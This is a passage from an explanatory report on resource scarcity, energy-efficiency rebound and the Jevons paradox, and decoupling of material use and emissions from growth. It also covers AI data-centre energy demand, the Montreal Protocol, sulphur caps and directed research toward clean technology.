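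Depletion is harder to rule out for metals. Aluminium, copper and tin all reached record prices in 2026, which the World Bank attributes to supply disruptions and to demand from renewable energy, electric vehicles and data centres. Poorer ores may have made the shortage worse, since they make new mines slower and more expensive to build. The World Bank expects metal prices to fall by only 3% in 2027, and a mine can take a decade or more to open, so nobody will know for some time whether new supply can bring prices down. If prices kept rising steadily after the new mines opened, that would be much better evidence of depletion than one record year.

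People can be better off even when demand pushes up the price of a material. Marginal Revolution's *A note on the Simon-Ehrlich Bet* gives the example of cold fusion. If it worked, palladium might become permanently expensive, but people would be much better off. The same may be true of copper if buyers want it for machines that replace oil. The post also says Simon knew that prices do not measure scarcity, which is hard to reconcile with his book, where he recommends using them for that purpose.

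One year of sharp price rises would not reverse the long fall in time prices either. If wages rose by 4% in 2026 and the materials in the Simon Abundance Index became 23% more expensive, an hour's work would still buy about 2.9 times as much of them as it did in 1980.

### Damage without a price

Ehrlich died in March 2026. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend, reports that he admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to understand how markets bring commodity prices down. He had also come to think that nature's most important contributions to human welfare are public goods, such as a stable climate and clean air, which nobody can buy or sell.

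Legal Planet concludes that Ehrlich was "ultimately right". He was right that the first bet could not test what mattered most to him, but he had agreed to its terms. The lack of a price for clean air also does not show that the air is getting worse. To find that out, someone has to measure the air itself, as several of the trends he and Schneider proposed in 1995 would have required.

Prices can also fall as environmental damage rises. Suppose one smelter treats its waste and another pours it into a river. The second has lower costs, so it can sell its metal for less. If it takes over the market, the real price and the time price of metal both fall, but only because the river downstream is dirtier. A tax on the waste would add a charge for the damage to the price of the metal, but the size of the charge would depend on how much a government decided the river was worth.

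## How much of each efficiency gain does rebound take back?

A falling fuel price suggests that fuel is not running short, but it cannot show whether more efficient engines and boilers reduce how much people burn. That depends on the size of the rebound, which economists have estimated fairly well for driving and home heating but much less well for whole economies.

### Driving and home heating

A car that goes 25% further on a litre of petrol costs 20% less to fuel per kilometre. A 20% fall in the petrol price lowers the cost per kilometre by the same amount, and petrol prices change often, so many researchers estimate the rebound from how much more people drive when petrol gets cheaper. Simply comparing how far people drive efficient and inefficient cars would be misleading, because people who expect to drive a lot have more reason to buy an efficient car.

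In *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (2007), Small and Van Dender estimated distance driven and fuel efficiency together, using data on American states from 1966 to 2001. They found a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22.2% in the long run, once people had time to adjust. It shrank as Americans became richer and petrol became cheaper. At the incomes and petrol prices of 1997–2001, they put the long-run rebound at only 10.7%. With the same incomes but the average petrol price of the whole period, it was 15.3%, so higher incomes seem to explain about 60% of the decline and cheaper petrol most of the rest. One likely reason income matters is that a well-paid driver's time is worth more than the fuel. If petrol became expensive again relative to incomes, the rebound should grow.

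*The rebound effect in road transport* combines 1,120 estimates from 74 studies and finds somewhat higher averages of 10–12% in the short run and 26–29% in the long run.

These figures may be too high if drivers pay more attention to the price at the pump than to their car's efficiency. In *Rebound 2007*, Greene found from national figures for 1966–2007 that Americans drove less when petrol became expensive, but he found no direct effect of fuel efficiency on how far they drove. On the other hand, studies of distance miss the part of the gain that buyers take as a bigger or faster car. *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2019) cites figures showing that the fuel economy of American cars improved by only 6.5% in recent decades, while their horsepower rose by 80% and their weight by 12%. Some of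 the increase in power and weight would have happened anyway as incomes rose.

Researchers can compare how much heating fuel a family uses before and after insulating its home. If the saving is smaller than expected, the cause may be rebound, because the family kept the rooms warmer, or it may be badly fitted insulation. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009) concluded in *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* that the direct rebound for household energy services in rich countries is generally below 30%.

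The estimated rebound rises when researchers count how households spend the money they save. Stern reports that Mona Chitnis and Steve Sorrell, who included this spending, estimated the total rebound for British households at 41% for gas (used mostly for heating), 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel. These estimates still leave out changes in energy prices and economic growth.

### Two centuries of artificial light

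Lighting has a much longer record. In Fouquet and Pearson's figures for Britain, use of light grew faster than the thousandfold gain in efficiency between 1800 and 2000, so the energy each person used for lighting rose about 6.5-fold. But the price of light fell by more than efficiency alone can explain. The price of energy must also have fallen by about two-thirds, so the extra use cannot all be due to efficiency.

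Stern describes a study by Jeffrey Tsao and colleagues, who found that spending on light has stayed a constant share of national income for three centuries. If demand for light grows in proportion to income, and efficiency explains the whole fall in its price, a constant share means a direct rebound of 100%.

The British figures do not fit a constant share, however. Real spending on light per person only about doubled while incomes rose fifteenfold, so light's share of income fell by nearly 90%. We would expect this if people eventually have about as much light as they want. Fouquet and Pearson's later estimates support this explanation, since they found that demand for light was very sensitive to price in the second half of the nineteenth century and much less so by the end of the twentieth. Efficiency gains probably did backfire for the Victorians, whose evening lighting we would find very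 dim, but they are much less likely to backfire when someone fits an LED bulb in a house that is already bright.

### Simulating a whole economy

Most economy-wide estimates of rebound come from computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for how firms, households and foreign buyers respond to prices. Modellers typically run the model twice, the second time with energy, say, 5% more productive in every industry, and compare energy use in the two runs. Because prices, wages and trade can all change, the result includes effects that a study of motorists would miss.

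Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 21 such studies and found an average rebound of 58%, with a median of 55%. The estimates depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. In one model of Italy, the rebound ranged from 5% to 210% depending on the values chosen. For the same 5% efficiency improvement, the rebound was more than 130% in a model of Scotland but about 30% in a model of the United Kingdom. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its producers become more efficient they can win many more customers there. Some of the extra energy use in Scotland would then replace energy use elsewhere in Britain.

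The most influential assumption is how easily firms can use energy in place of labour and capital. Stern gives a simple formula by Saunders for the short run, with the price of energy fixed:

R = σ / (1 − S)

σ is again the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, and S is energy's share of costs. If energy makes up 10% of costs, the rebound is 37% when σ is 0.33, 67% when it is 0.6 and 111% when it is 1. Economists do not agree on which value is right. Some research puts σ between 0.6 and 1, but the economist Derek Lemoine used values averaging about 0.33 in a more detailed model of the American economy and found a rebound of 38%.

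Nearly all these models also ignore the cost of improving efficiency, which biases their rebound estimates upward. A more efficient boiler usually costs more, so its owner has less money to spend on other things and the rebound is smaller. The models also leave out the larger rebound from technologies that save labour as well as energy, which biases the estimates downward.

Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to a study by Terry Barker and others, who used a model of the world economy fitted to past data. Barker's team simulated policies that the International Energy Agency (IEA) had recommended, including the investment required, and estimated a rebound of about 50% by 2030. These policies are closer to what governments do than a free efficiency improvement in every industry, but the team assumed the direct part of the rebound instead of estimating it.

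### Estimating rebound from past shocks

Other economists estimate rebound from past energy use. Bruns and colleagues used recent American data on energy use, energy prices and national output to predict the next values of all three. They separated the prediction errors into statistically independent "shocks". They interpreted a fall in energy use that neither prices nor output could explain as an efficiency gain, and followed energy use over the next few years. If energy use falls by 1% at first and is still 0.5% lower two years later, the rebound is 50%.

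Two later studies build on this method. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, extended it to four European countries and added information from 41 to 56 other economic series per country, such as exchange rates and industrial production. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, let the relationships between the variables change over time to compare booms and recessions.

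| Study | Countries and years | Estimated rebound | Time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruns and colleagues | United States, 1973–2016 | 99–117% | Four years |
| Berner and colleagues | France, Germany, Italy and the UK, 2008–2019, and the United States | 78–101% | Two years |
| Santetti | United States, 1976–2024 | Close to 100%, and above it in the early 1990s with monthly data | About three years |

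These results strongly support Jevons only if the shocks are efficiency gains. An unusually mild winter also reduces energy use without any change in prices or output, and energy use then returns to normal. In the American data, this would look like an efficiency gain with a rebound of 100%. Bruns and colleagues note that their shock appears to be temporary. An efficiency gain should lower energy prices, but in three of the five countries that Berner and colleagues studied, the central estimate was that prices rose in the month of the shock, though the margins of error include no change.

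Santetti removed the long-run trend from energy use before estimating the rebound. That may push his estimates towards 100%, because a lasting reduction in energy use would gradually become part of the trend he removed. He found the largest rebounds in the early 1990s and linked them to falling energy prices and rapid growth.

The method can also underestimate rebound, because it misses any rebound that happens immediately, such as when a carmaker puts a more efficient engine in a heavier car. Bruns and colleagues calculate that if the true rebound is 50% and the shock they observe is only three-quarters of the true efficiency gain, the method would estimate the rebound at 33%. This error is smaller when the true rebound is close to 100%.

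The three studies share a method, and the first two share most of their authors, so they do not independently confirm one another. Stern, one of those authors, acknowledges that many economists distrust this kind of analysis and that it is easy to question whether it has identified efficiency gains at all. He thinks the most credible estimate so far comes from Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin, who fitted a growth model to American data for 1960–2011 and found a rebound of 102%. But in their model, cheaper equipment raises energy use whatever values the other parameters take, so part of that result comes from the model's design.

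### Why the estimates differ so much

Some studies of China miss most of the rebound because they treat the fall in energy use per unit of output as the efficiency gain. As Stern points out, that fall already reflects most of the rebound. If σ is 0.7, a 10% gain in efficiency lowers energy use per unit of output by only about 3%, because firms respond by using more energy services.

Small statistical choices can also have large effects. Morakinyo Adetutu and colleagues studied 55 countries and found a rebound of 90% in the short run but −36% in the long run, which would mean that people eventually save more energy than the efficiency gain alone would produce. Stern attributes the negative figure to how they calculated the long-run effect. They assumed that each year's energy use depends heavily on the previous year's, so their model multiplies any short-run saving by about 13. The 10% of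 the potential saving left after the short-run rebound therefore becomes more than 130% in the long run.

Such results make averages unreliable. Brockway and colleagues report a mean of 71% for 12 studies that used methods other than general equilibrium models. To get that figure, they must have counted Adetutu's study at 90%, not −36%. They also included a study with a mean of 150%, whose estimates for single countries ran from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. Without these two studies, the mean is about 61%. They say that ten of the 12 studies found a rebound of about 50% or more, but their table lists three of the 12 at 40% or less. Their conclusion that rebound may take back more than half of the expected savings is still reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than rough agreement among 33 studies would suggest.

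Comparisons between countries also point to a large rebound. According to Stern, Arthur van Benthem found that developing countries use about as much energy per unit of output as rich countries did at the same income, although their cars and appliances are far more efficient. Purchases of more energy-intensive goods and changes in industry have offset the savings. Rebound may explain much of this, but people also tend to buy cars and air conditioners as they become richer, whether or not these are efficient. Rob Hart tried to separate the two explanations using data from rich countries, and attributed a rebound of 50% to efficiency and the rest of the shift to higher incomes.

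### What energy forecasts assume

Many plans for limiting climate change rely on energy efficiency. Between 1971 and 2018, the world's energy use per unit of output fell by 1.2% a year. Brockway and colleagues examined 17 scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the IEA, oil companies and others, and found that on average they projected a fall of 2.5% a year in the 2020s. The actual fall had reached that rate in only four of the 47 years to 2018.

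The models behind these scenarios include few of the ways rebound occurs. In 2012 the IEA said it assumed an economy-wide rebound of 10%, but later editions of its outlook do not mention the figure. Suppose output grows by 2.5% a year and efficiency gains would cut energy use by 2% a year without rebound. After 25 years, energy use is 18% higher with a rebound of 10% and 48% higher with a rebound of 55%.

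The historical 1.2% rate already includes rebound, so rebound is no reason to expect slower progress than in the past. But it does give reason to doubt that twice as much effort on efficiency would double the rate. Rebound is less of a danger in scenarios where a high carbon price drives the efficiency gains, because expensive energy discourages extra use. Brockway and colleagues accept that such gains may rebound less than the costless improvements in most of the studies they reviewed.

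### Artificial intelligence and data centres

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that appeared to be much cheaper to train and run than rival models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that this was another example of the Jevons paradox and that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient.

Data centres' electricity consumption grew by about 12% a year from 2017 and reached 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to IEA figures cited in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026). The IEA expected it to reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which would require growth of nearly 15% a year. Google's emissions rose by 54% between 2019 and 2024, and Microsoft's by 23% between 2020 and 2024.

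None of this confirms Nadella's prediction. The figures for 2024 predate it, and the figure for 2030 is a projection. Data centres also do much besides AI. And people use AI more partly because it can do more, which would have increased demand even if each answer had cost the same.

Whether greater efficiency backfires here depends on whether it saves only electricity or chips as well. Suppose electricity accounts for 10% of the cost of running an AI model, with chips and buildings making up most of the rest, and that demand has a price elasticity of 1.5. A chip that does the same work with half the electricity makes each answer only 5% cheaper, so people use about 8% more AI and electricity use falls by 46%. A model that needs half as much computation saves chips as well as electricity, so each answer costs half as much. Use then nearly triples, and electricity use rises by 41%. DeepSeek's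 improvement was mostly a reduction in computation, which makes backfire much more plausible than it would be for a more efficient chip.

AI could also change energy use outside data centres. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimated which tasks AI could affect in each American occupation and linked the occupations to the energy that offices, factories and commercial transport use. They calculated the change in energy use from the saving per unit of activity, η, and the growth in activity, ε:

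change = (1 − η) × (1 + ε) − 1

If an efficiency gain cuts the energy used per unit of activity by a fraction η, total energy use still rises when activity grows by more than η / (1 − η). For a 20% saving, that threshold is 25%. One estimate is that full adoption of AI would cut annual energy use by 0.22 quads in commercial buildings but raise it by 1.25 quads in industry and 1.12 quads in transport (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 terawatt-hours). The net increase of 2.16 quads is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

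These numbers depend heavily on assumed values of ε, because nobody has measured how AI affects activity in these sectors. At the middle of the ranges that He and colleagues chose, transport would use about 20% less energy per unit of activity, but activity would grow by about 72%. They drew partly on a long-run rebound of about 32% for road transport, and seem to have treated such percentages as growth in activity. A 32% rebound means that extra driving takes back about a third of the fuel saving, which requires far less growth in activity. Converting rebound into activity growth more cautiously lowers their total to 1.1 quads. AI could still increase freight by more than better engines have, since it may save wages as well as fuel, but this is still conjecture.

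### When does efficiency backfire?

For most household energy uses in rich countries, the direct rebound is well below 100%. The economy-wide rebound is probably above 50% and could be close to 100%, but nobody has shown that backfire, a rebound of more than 100%, is the general rule.

Backfire is most likely where people still want much more of a service than they can afford. That was true of light in Victorian Britain and is true today of cooling and transport in many poor countries. Backfire is also more likely where a producer can take customers from its competitors, as Scottish electricity companies could in the models.

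Rebound also depends on energy's share of costs. Brockway and colleagues report a Norwegian simulation in which rebound exceeded 100% in energy-intensive metal production but was modest in fisheries and road transport. Lemoine estimated a rebound of 80% for efficiency improvements in the energy industry itself, compared with 28% elsewhere, because improvements in that industry make energy cheaper for everyone.

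The evidence is thinnest for the general-purpose technologies that Sorrell and Dimitropoulos thought most likely to backfire, because their effects spread over decades and through almost every industry. Jevons may well have been right about steam, which was such a technology in the Britain of his day.

### What taxes and caps do to rebound

A fuel tax can cancel rebound, but it may have to be large. Santetti cites a model of Austria in which households used fossil fuels 10% more efficiently and the rebound was 65%. A tax of about 10% would have kept the fuel cost of heating a room or driving a kilometre the same. Cancelling the whole rebound took a tax of 43%, because most of the rebound came from other spending and from changes elsewhere in the economy. The tax also has to keep rising if efficiency keeps improving. With gains of 2% a year, the price of fuel including tax would have to double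 in 35 years just to keep the cost of heating or driving constant.

Efficiency standards can work in a similar way if they are expensive to meet. Stern describes a model by Don Fullerton and Chi Ta in which a costly standard leaves consumers with less to spend, so they save more energy than the standard requires. But if an inventor then finds a cheaper way to meet the same standard, the result is backfire. Cars, for example, would be no more efficient than the law required, but they would be cheaper, leaving people more money to spend on driving and everything else.

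Berner and colleagues point out that a binding cap limits emissions however large the rebound is. But under a fixed cap, efficiency gains do not reduce emissions, because others can use the permits that an efficient firm no longer needs. The gains do make the cap cheaper to meet, so a government may find it easier to lower the cap.

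## Are resource use and pollution falling as economies grow?

The size of the rebound does not settle whether total use is rising or falling. The record differs for materials, energy and carbon dioxide.

### Materials

The world extracted 30.9 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 106.6 billion in 2024, according to UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. The total covers crops, timber and other biomass; fossil fuels; metal ores; and minerals such as sand and gravel. The impact identity splits this growth into three factors.

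| | 1970 | 2024 | Ratio | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.7 billion | 8.1 billion | 2.19 | +1.5% |
| Output per person (2014 dollars) | $4,882 | $11,591 | 2.37 | +1.6% |
| Material per dollar of output | 1.71 kg | 1.14 kg | 0.66 | −0.8% |
| Total extraction | 30.9 billion tonnes | 106.6 billion tonnes | 3.45 | +2.3% |

Population and income contributed about equally to the growth in material use, and the fall in material per dollar offset only a quarter of their combined effect. UNEP's breakdown by period implies that material per dollar fell by about 30% between 1970 and 2000 but by only 6% since. Much of the world's economic growth since 2000 has been in countries such as China that were moving from farming to industry and building cities, which takes a lot of material for each dollar earned. The slowdown therefore does not mean that engineers stopped making improvements.

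Sand, gravel, clay and similar minerals account for more than half of the increase in tonnage up to 2020. These minerals are mostly plentiful, so total tonnage is a poor measure of depletion, but making the cement for concrete releases a lot of carbon dioxide.

Recycling supplied 9% of the materials the world used in 2019. UNEP estimates that it could technically supply at most 30–40% in the present economy. About 40% of materials are food, animal feed or fuel, which people cannot recover after use, and half of the rest goes into buildings, machines and other goods that last for years. As long as that stock keeps growing, scrap from old goods cannot supply all the material for new ones.

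A newer series in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) shows a worse trend, with the world's direct use of materials rising 25%, from 92.1 billion tonnes in 2015 to 115.1 billion in 2022. World output grew by about a fifth in those years, so on these figures material use grew faster than output and there was not even relative decoupling. The two series give different levels of use for the years they share, so the safest conclusion is that use grew strongly, which both show.

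### Energy and carbon dioxide

Energy has a better record. Over the past 75 years, world energy demand has grown sixfold while the economy has grown 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Energy use per unit of output has therefore fallen by 57%, or about 1.1% a year. But total supply rose by 1.7% in 2025 and passed 600 exajoules for the first time (an exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the year's growth in demand at 1.3%.

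Carbon dioxide comes closest to absolute decoupling. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions could still increase. Deforestation and peat fires would bring the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

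Growth in total emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 to 0.3% a year in the decade after. World output grew by nearly 3% a year in the second decade, so emissions per unit of output fell by roughly 2.5% a year. That is about twice as fast as energy per unit of output has fallen over the long run. Cleaner energy and a 21% fall in average emissions from land use each explain part of the difference.

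Even so, carbon dioxide is building up in the air. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects that the concentration will rise by 2.2 parts per million this year to 427.7, although land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit. Each year, new methods of removing carbon dioxide, as opposed to planting trees, offset less than half an hour of fossil emissions.

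### Did rich countries simply import more?

CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. Counts like this normally assign emissions to the country where the fuel burns, so they exclude the emissions from making imported goods.

Consumption-based accounts correct for this:

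consumption-based emissions = emissions at home + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

Statisticians do the same for materials and call the result the material footprint. According to the UN Statistics Division, high-income countries used 24.1 billion tonnes of materials directly in 2022, but their footprint was 29.8 billion tonnes, 24% more. Imports and exports cancel out globally, so trade cannot explain why global emissions have nearly stopped growing.

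In 2020 Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of decoupling and found that relative decoupling was common for materials and emissions, but lasting absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrial countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling for carbon dioxide, though it was weaker when studies counted imports. Haberl's team concluded that decoupling at the rates seen so far could not achieve large, rapid cuts, and that countries would also need strict limits and lower consumption.

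Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 of 36 high-income countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, based on consumption-based emissions. But at the rates they had achieved, these countries would on average need more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%. A country that made this cut at a steady rate over 220 years would reduce its emissions by about 1.4% a year and emit about 70 times its current annual total over that period.

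Vogel and Hickel set a severe standard by dividing the carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming equally among the world's people. That budget is now 150 billion tonnes, or about 18 tonnes per person. A typical rich country emits that much per person in two or three years. But the countries also fail the easier test of staying within an equal share of the budget for 2°C. For an even chance of staying below 2°C, CSIRO gives a budget of 1,035 billion tonnes, or about 126 tonnes per person. A country that emits 10 tonnes per person would have to cut its emissions by about 8% a year to stay within its share.

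These studies extend past rates into the future, as Simon did with metal prices, but here the pessimists expect the trend to continue, while the optimists expect it to change. The optimists have a reasonable case for carbon, because solar power and electric cars were too expensive to matter during most of the years the studies cover. Their case is weaker for materials, where nothing similar has happened.

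### More from less?

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known optimist on this question, argued in *More from Less* (2019) that Americans had passed the peak in their use of most materials. By 2015 their annual use of steel was about 15% below its peak, aluminium 32% and copper 40%, although the economy had kept growing. He attributed these declines to competition, which rewards firms for using less metal, and to new products such as the smartphone, which replaced cameras, radios and paper maps.

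Critics replied that McAfee's figures covered metal that American factories bought, but not the metal inside imported cars and washing machines. Material footprints include that metal, and they partly support his claim. UNEP finds that North America's footprint per person fell by 17% between 2000 and 2020. The population grew by about 18%, so the total footprint hardly changed while the economy grew by about 40%. That is a real achievement, but McAfee described a decline in the total.

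McAfee listed capitalism, technology, public awareness and responsive government as the forces that reduce harm. He did not expect markets to deal with pollution by themselves.

### The environmental Kuznets curve

In the early 1990s the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air pollution in cities around the world. As national income rose, sulphur dioxide and smoke increased in poor countries but decreased in richer ones. Other economists named this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. If the pattern held generally, continued economic growth would eventually reverse the environmental damage it had caused.

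Researchers usually test for the curve by fitting

ln E = a + b × ln y + c × (ln y)²

where E is pollution per person and y is income per person. If b is positive and c negative, pollution peaks at an income of e^(−b/2c). Small errors move the peak a long way. With b = 4 and c = −0.22, pollution peaks at about $8,900 per person, but with c = −0.20 it peaks at $22,000.

The income at which pollution peaks also depends on which countries are studied. In 2001, David Stern and Michael Common estimated that sulphur emissions peaked at an income of about $9,000 per person when they used data from rich countries alone. When they added poorer countries, the peak moved above $100,000, which no country had reached. Stern thinks growth tends to raise emissions at every income, while cleaner methods spread over time to both rich and poor countries. Rich countries grow slowly, so cleaner methods can cut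 their emissions faster than growth raises them.

World Bank researchers found in 1992 that dirty drinking water became less common as soon as incomes rose, while city smoke and sulphur got worse and then better. Household rubbish and carbon dioxide per person kept rising with income. People who breathe smoke can press their own government to act, and the remedy costs a small part of their income. Most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, falls on people who live in other countries or are not yet born.

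Carbon dioxide emissions no longer rise with income as consistently as they once did, but they don't reliably fall as countries become rich either. The Global Carbon Budget projects that in 2026 emissions will fall 0.9% in China and rise 4.4% in India. In the United States, which is much richer than China, emissions rose in 2025. Policy and the price of solar panels seem to matter at least as much as income.

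Material use per person appears to level off at high incomes without falling much. In 2022, the material footprint was 3.1 tonnes per person in low-income countries, 23.8 in upper-middle-income countries and 23.3 in high-income countries. If everyone used 23.3 tonnes, the world total would be about 60% higher than the actual 2022 total.

### Two kinds of damage that did fall

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe gases for refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest American producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back its research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked too expensive to sell. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer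 over Antarctica. DuPont resumed its research, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They first promised to halve CFC production and later to end it. They have now eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the gases the treaty controls.

The treaty limited total production rather than the amount in each refrigerator, so rising demand for refrigerators could not cancel the gain. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay. Invention mattered because few governments would have given up refrigeration, but DuPont's history suggests that the rules determined when the invention reached the market. The main replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

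The technology to remove sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages lungs, existed long before it was widely used. Battersea power station in London was using "scrubbers" to wash sulphur out of its smoke in the 1930s, but most American coal stations still had none in 1990, when Congress capped their total emissions and let companies trade permits. Emissions from American power stations fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million in 2020, while electricity generation grew by about a third.

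The cap was only partly responsible for the fall in sulphur emissions. Cheaper rail freight had already made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive to distant power stations, and later rules and cheap natural gas closed many coal plants. But the economist David Popp found that the form of the rules also affected what engineers invented. Before 1990, new stations had to install scrubbers that removed a fixed share of the sulphur, and inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more. Once stations needed one fewer permit for each extra ton they removed, inventors also began making scrubbers that removed more sulphur.

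Ozone depletion and acid rain were easier to address than climate change. Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and power stations could cut sulfur emissions by installing scrubbers while still burning the same coal. Fossil fuels still provide 86% of the world's energy supply, so replacing them means changing far more equipment.

### Why a clean substitute differs from an efficiency gain

Suppose a petrol car emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. An engine that needs half the fuel could save one tonne, but if extra driving cancels 30% of that saving (the rebound effect), the car emits 1.3 tonnes. An electric car running on clean power might emit 5% as much per kilometre as the original car, or 0.1 tonnes a year over the same distance. Even if its owner drives twice as far, it emits 0.2 tonnes.

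The rebound in driving is larger in the second case, but it does little harm to the climate because each extra kilometre adds so little carbon. The extra driving still adds traffic and wear, and making more cars takes more metal. If the extra electricity comes from a coal station, much of the climate advantage disappears.

### Has clean power replaced fossil fuels or added to them?

In 2012 the sociologist Richard York used about fifty years of data from most of the world's countries to estimate how much fossil energy other sources had displaced. He controlled for income and other causes of demand. Each extra unit of non-fossil energy was associated with a drop of less than a quarter of a unit in fossil energy use. For electricity alone, the drop was less than a tenth of a unit. Nearly all the non-fossil electricity in his data came from dams and nuclear reactors, which governments often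 built alongside coal stations when they expected demand to rise sharply. If his controls missed some of that expected demand, he would have underestimated the displacement.

Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, report that world electricity generation grew by about 940 terawatt-hours, or 3%, in 2025, and that clean sources met all of the growth. Fossil generation was flat, with slightly less coal and slightly more gas. Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, reports that renewables also overtook coal as the largest source of electricity. If demand would have grown as much without the new clean power, each unit of it displaced a full unit of fossil power. If cheap solar power encouraged some of the extra demand, as it may have, it displaced less, but the extra use did not require more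 fossil fuel.

Outside power stations, clean energy has mostly added to fossil fuels. Over the past decade wind and solar power grew fivefold, but use of coal still rose by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%, and all three reached record highs in 2025. Electricity provides only about 22% of the energy that reaches users, so solar power cannot replace the fuel burned in boilers and lorries until they are replaced with electric ones. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in emissions, which fell by 0.9% in the power sector but rose by 0.7% overall.

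The 86% share overstates how much clean energy is needed to replace fossil fuels, because it counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, about two-thirds of which is lost as waste heat. Evans and Nam cite an estimate that transport takes in 105 units of energy, nearly all of it from oil, and turns only 20 into movement. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car.

Fossil emissions are expected to fall by about 0.15 billion tonnes in 2026, but largely because war has made oil expensive, which may not last. Emissions from oil are set to fall by 1.9%, while those from coal rise by 0.6%. CSIRO reports that wind, solar and electric vehicles will avoid about another 0.5 billion tonnes this year, offsetting two-thirds of the growth from rising demand. The remaining third would have raised emissions by about 0.25 billion tonnes, so other causes must account for the difference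 of roughly 0.4 billion tonnes. The most obvious is the oil shock.

A lasting fall in fossil power depends on whether wind and solar output keeps rising by more terawatt-hours than demand. Wind and solar supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in 2025 and grew by 18% that year. If they continue at that rate, demand grows by 3% a year and output from other clean sources stays level, fossil generation will be about 2,000 terawatt-hours, or roughly a tenth, lower in 2030 than in 2025. If wind and solar grow by only 12% a year, it will be about 900 terawatt-hours higher than in 2025. The Energy Institute warns in its review that grids and storage are not growing as fast as generation, so the slower rate is a real possibility.

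### Why research can stay with dirty technology

In 2012, Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues offered an explanation of why markets may not develop clean technology in time, even when it could eventually replace dirty technology. In their model, firms produce goods with a clean input and a dirty one, and scientists choose which to improve. Improving the scarcer input can be profitable because its price is higher. But the larger sector has more customers, and its scientists have more earlier work to build on. If the two inputs are good substitutes, these two advantages outweigh the higher price, so scientists improve the dirty input when its sector is larger.

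Leaving out the effect of the newest inventions, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research varies as

(A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(σ−1))

A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, α is the share of income that goes to machines, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between clean and dirty inputs. With α = 1/3 and σ = 3, if clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, its inventors earn about 40% as much as inventors of dirty technology. Scientists therefore work on dirty technology, and its lead grows. If the lead widens by 2% a year for 35 years, inventors of clean technology then earn only about 16% as much.

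A government can reverse this with a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research. Acemoglu's team found it best to use both, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would reduce output more than necessary. If the clean and dirty inputs are good enough substitutes, the policy can be temporary, because once clean technology is ahead, scientists will work on it for profit. Delaying the policy makes the switch take longer and cost more. In the model, if the dirty input relies on an exhaustible resource, its rising cost can also push research towards clean technology without any policy. But that helps only if the fuel becomes expensive before the damage is done, and the optimists' evidence suggests that fossil fuels will stay plentiful for a long time.

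Some evidence supports the model. Aghion and others found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices patented more electric and hybrid technology, while firms with a long history in petrol engines tended to keep improving them. Solar panels became cheap after Germany, China and others subsidised their use or manufacture, and their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total installed capacity. In contrast, costs rose in World3's comprehensive-technology run.

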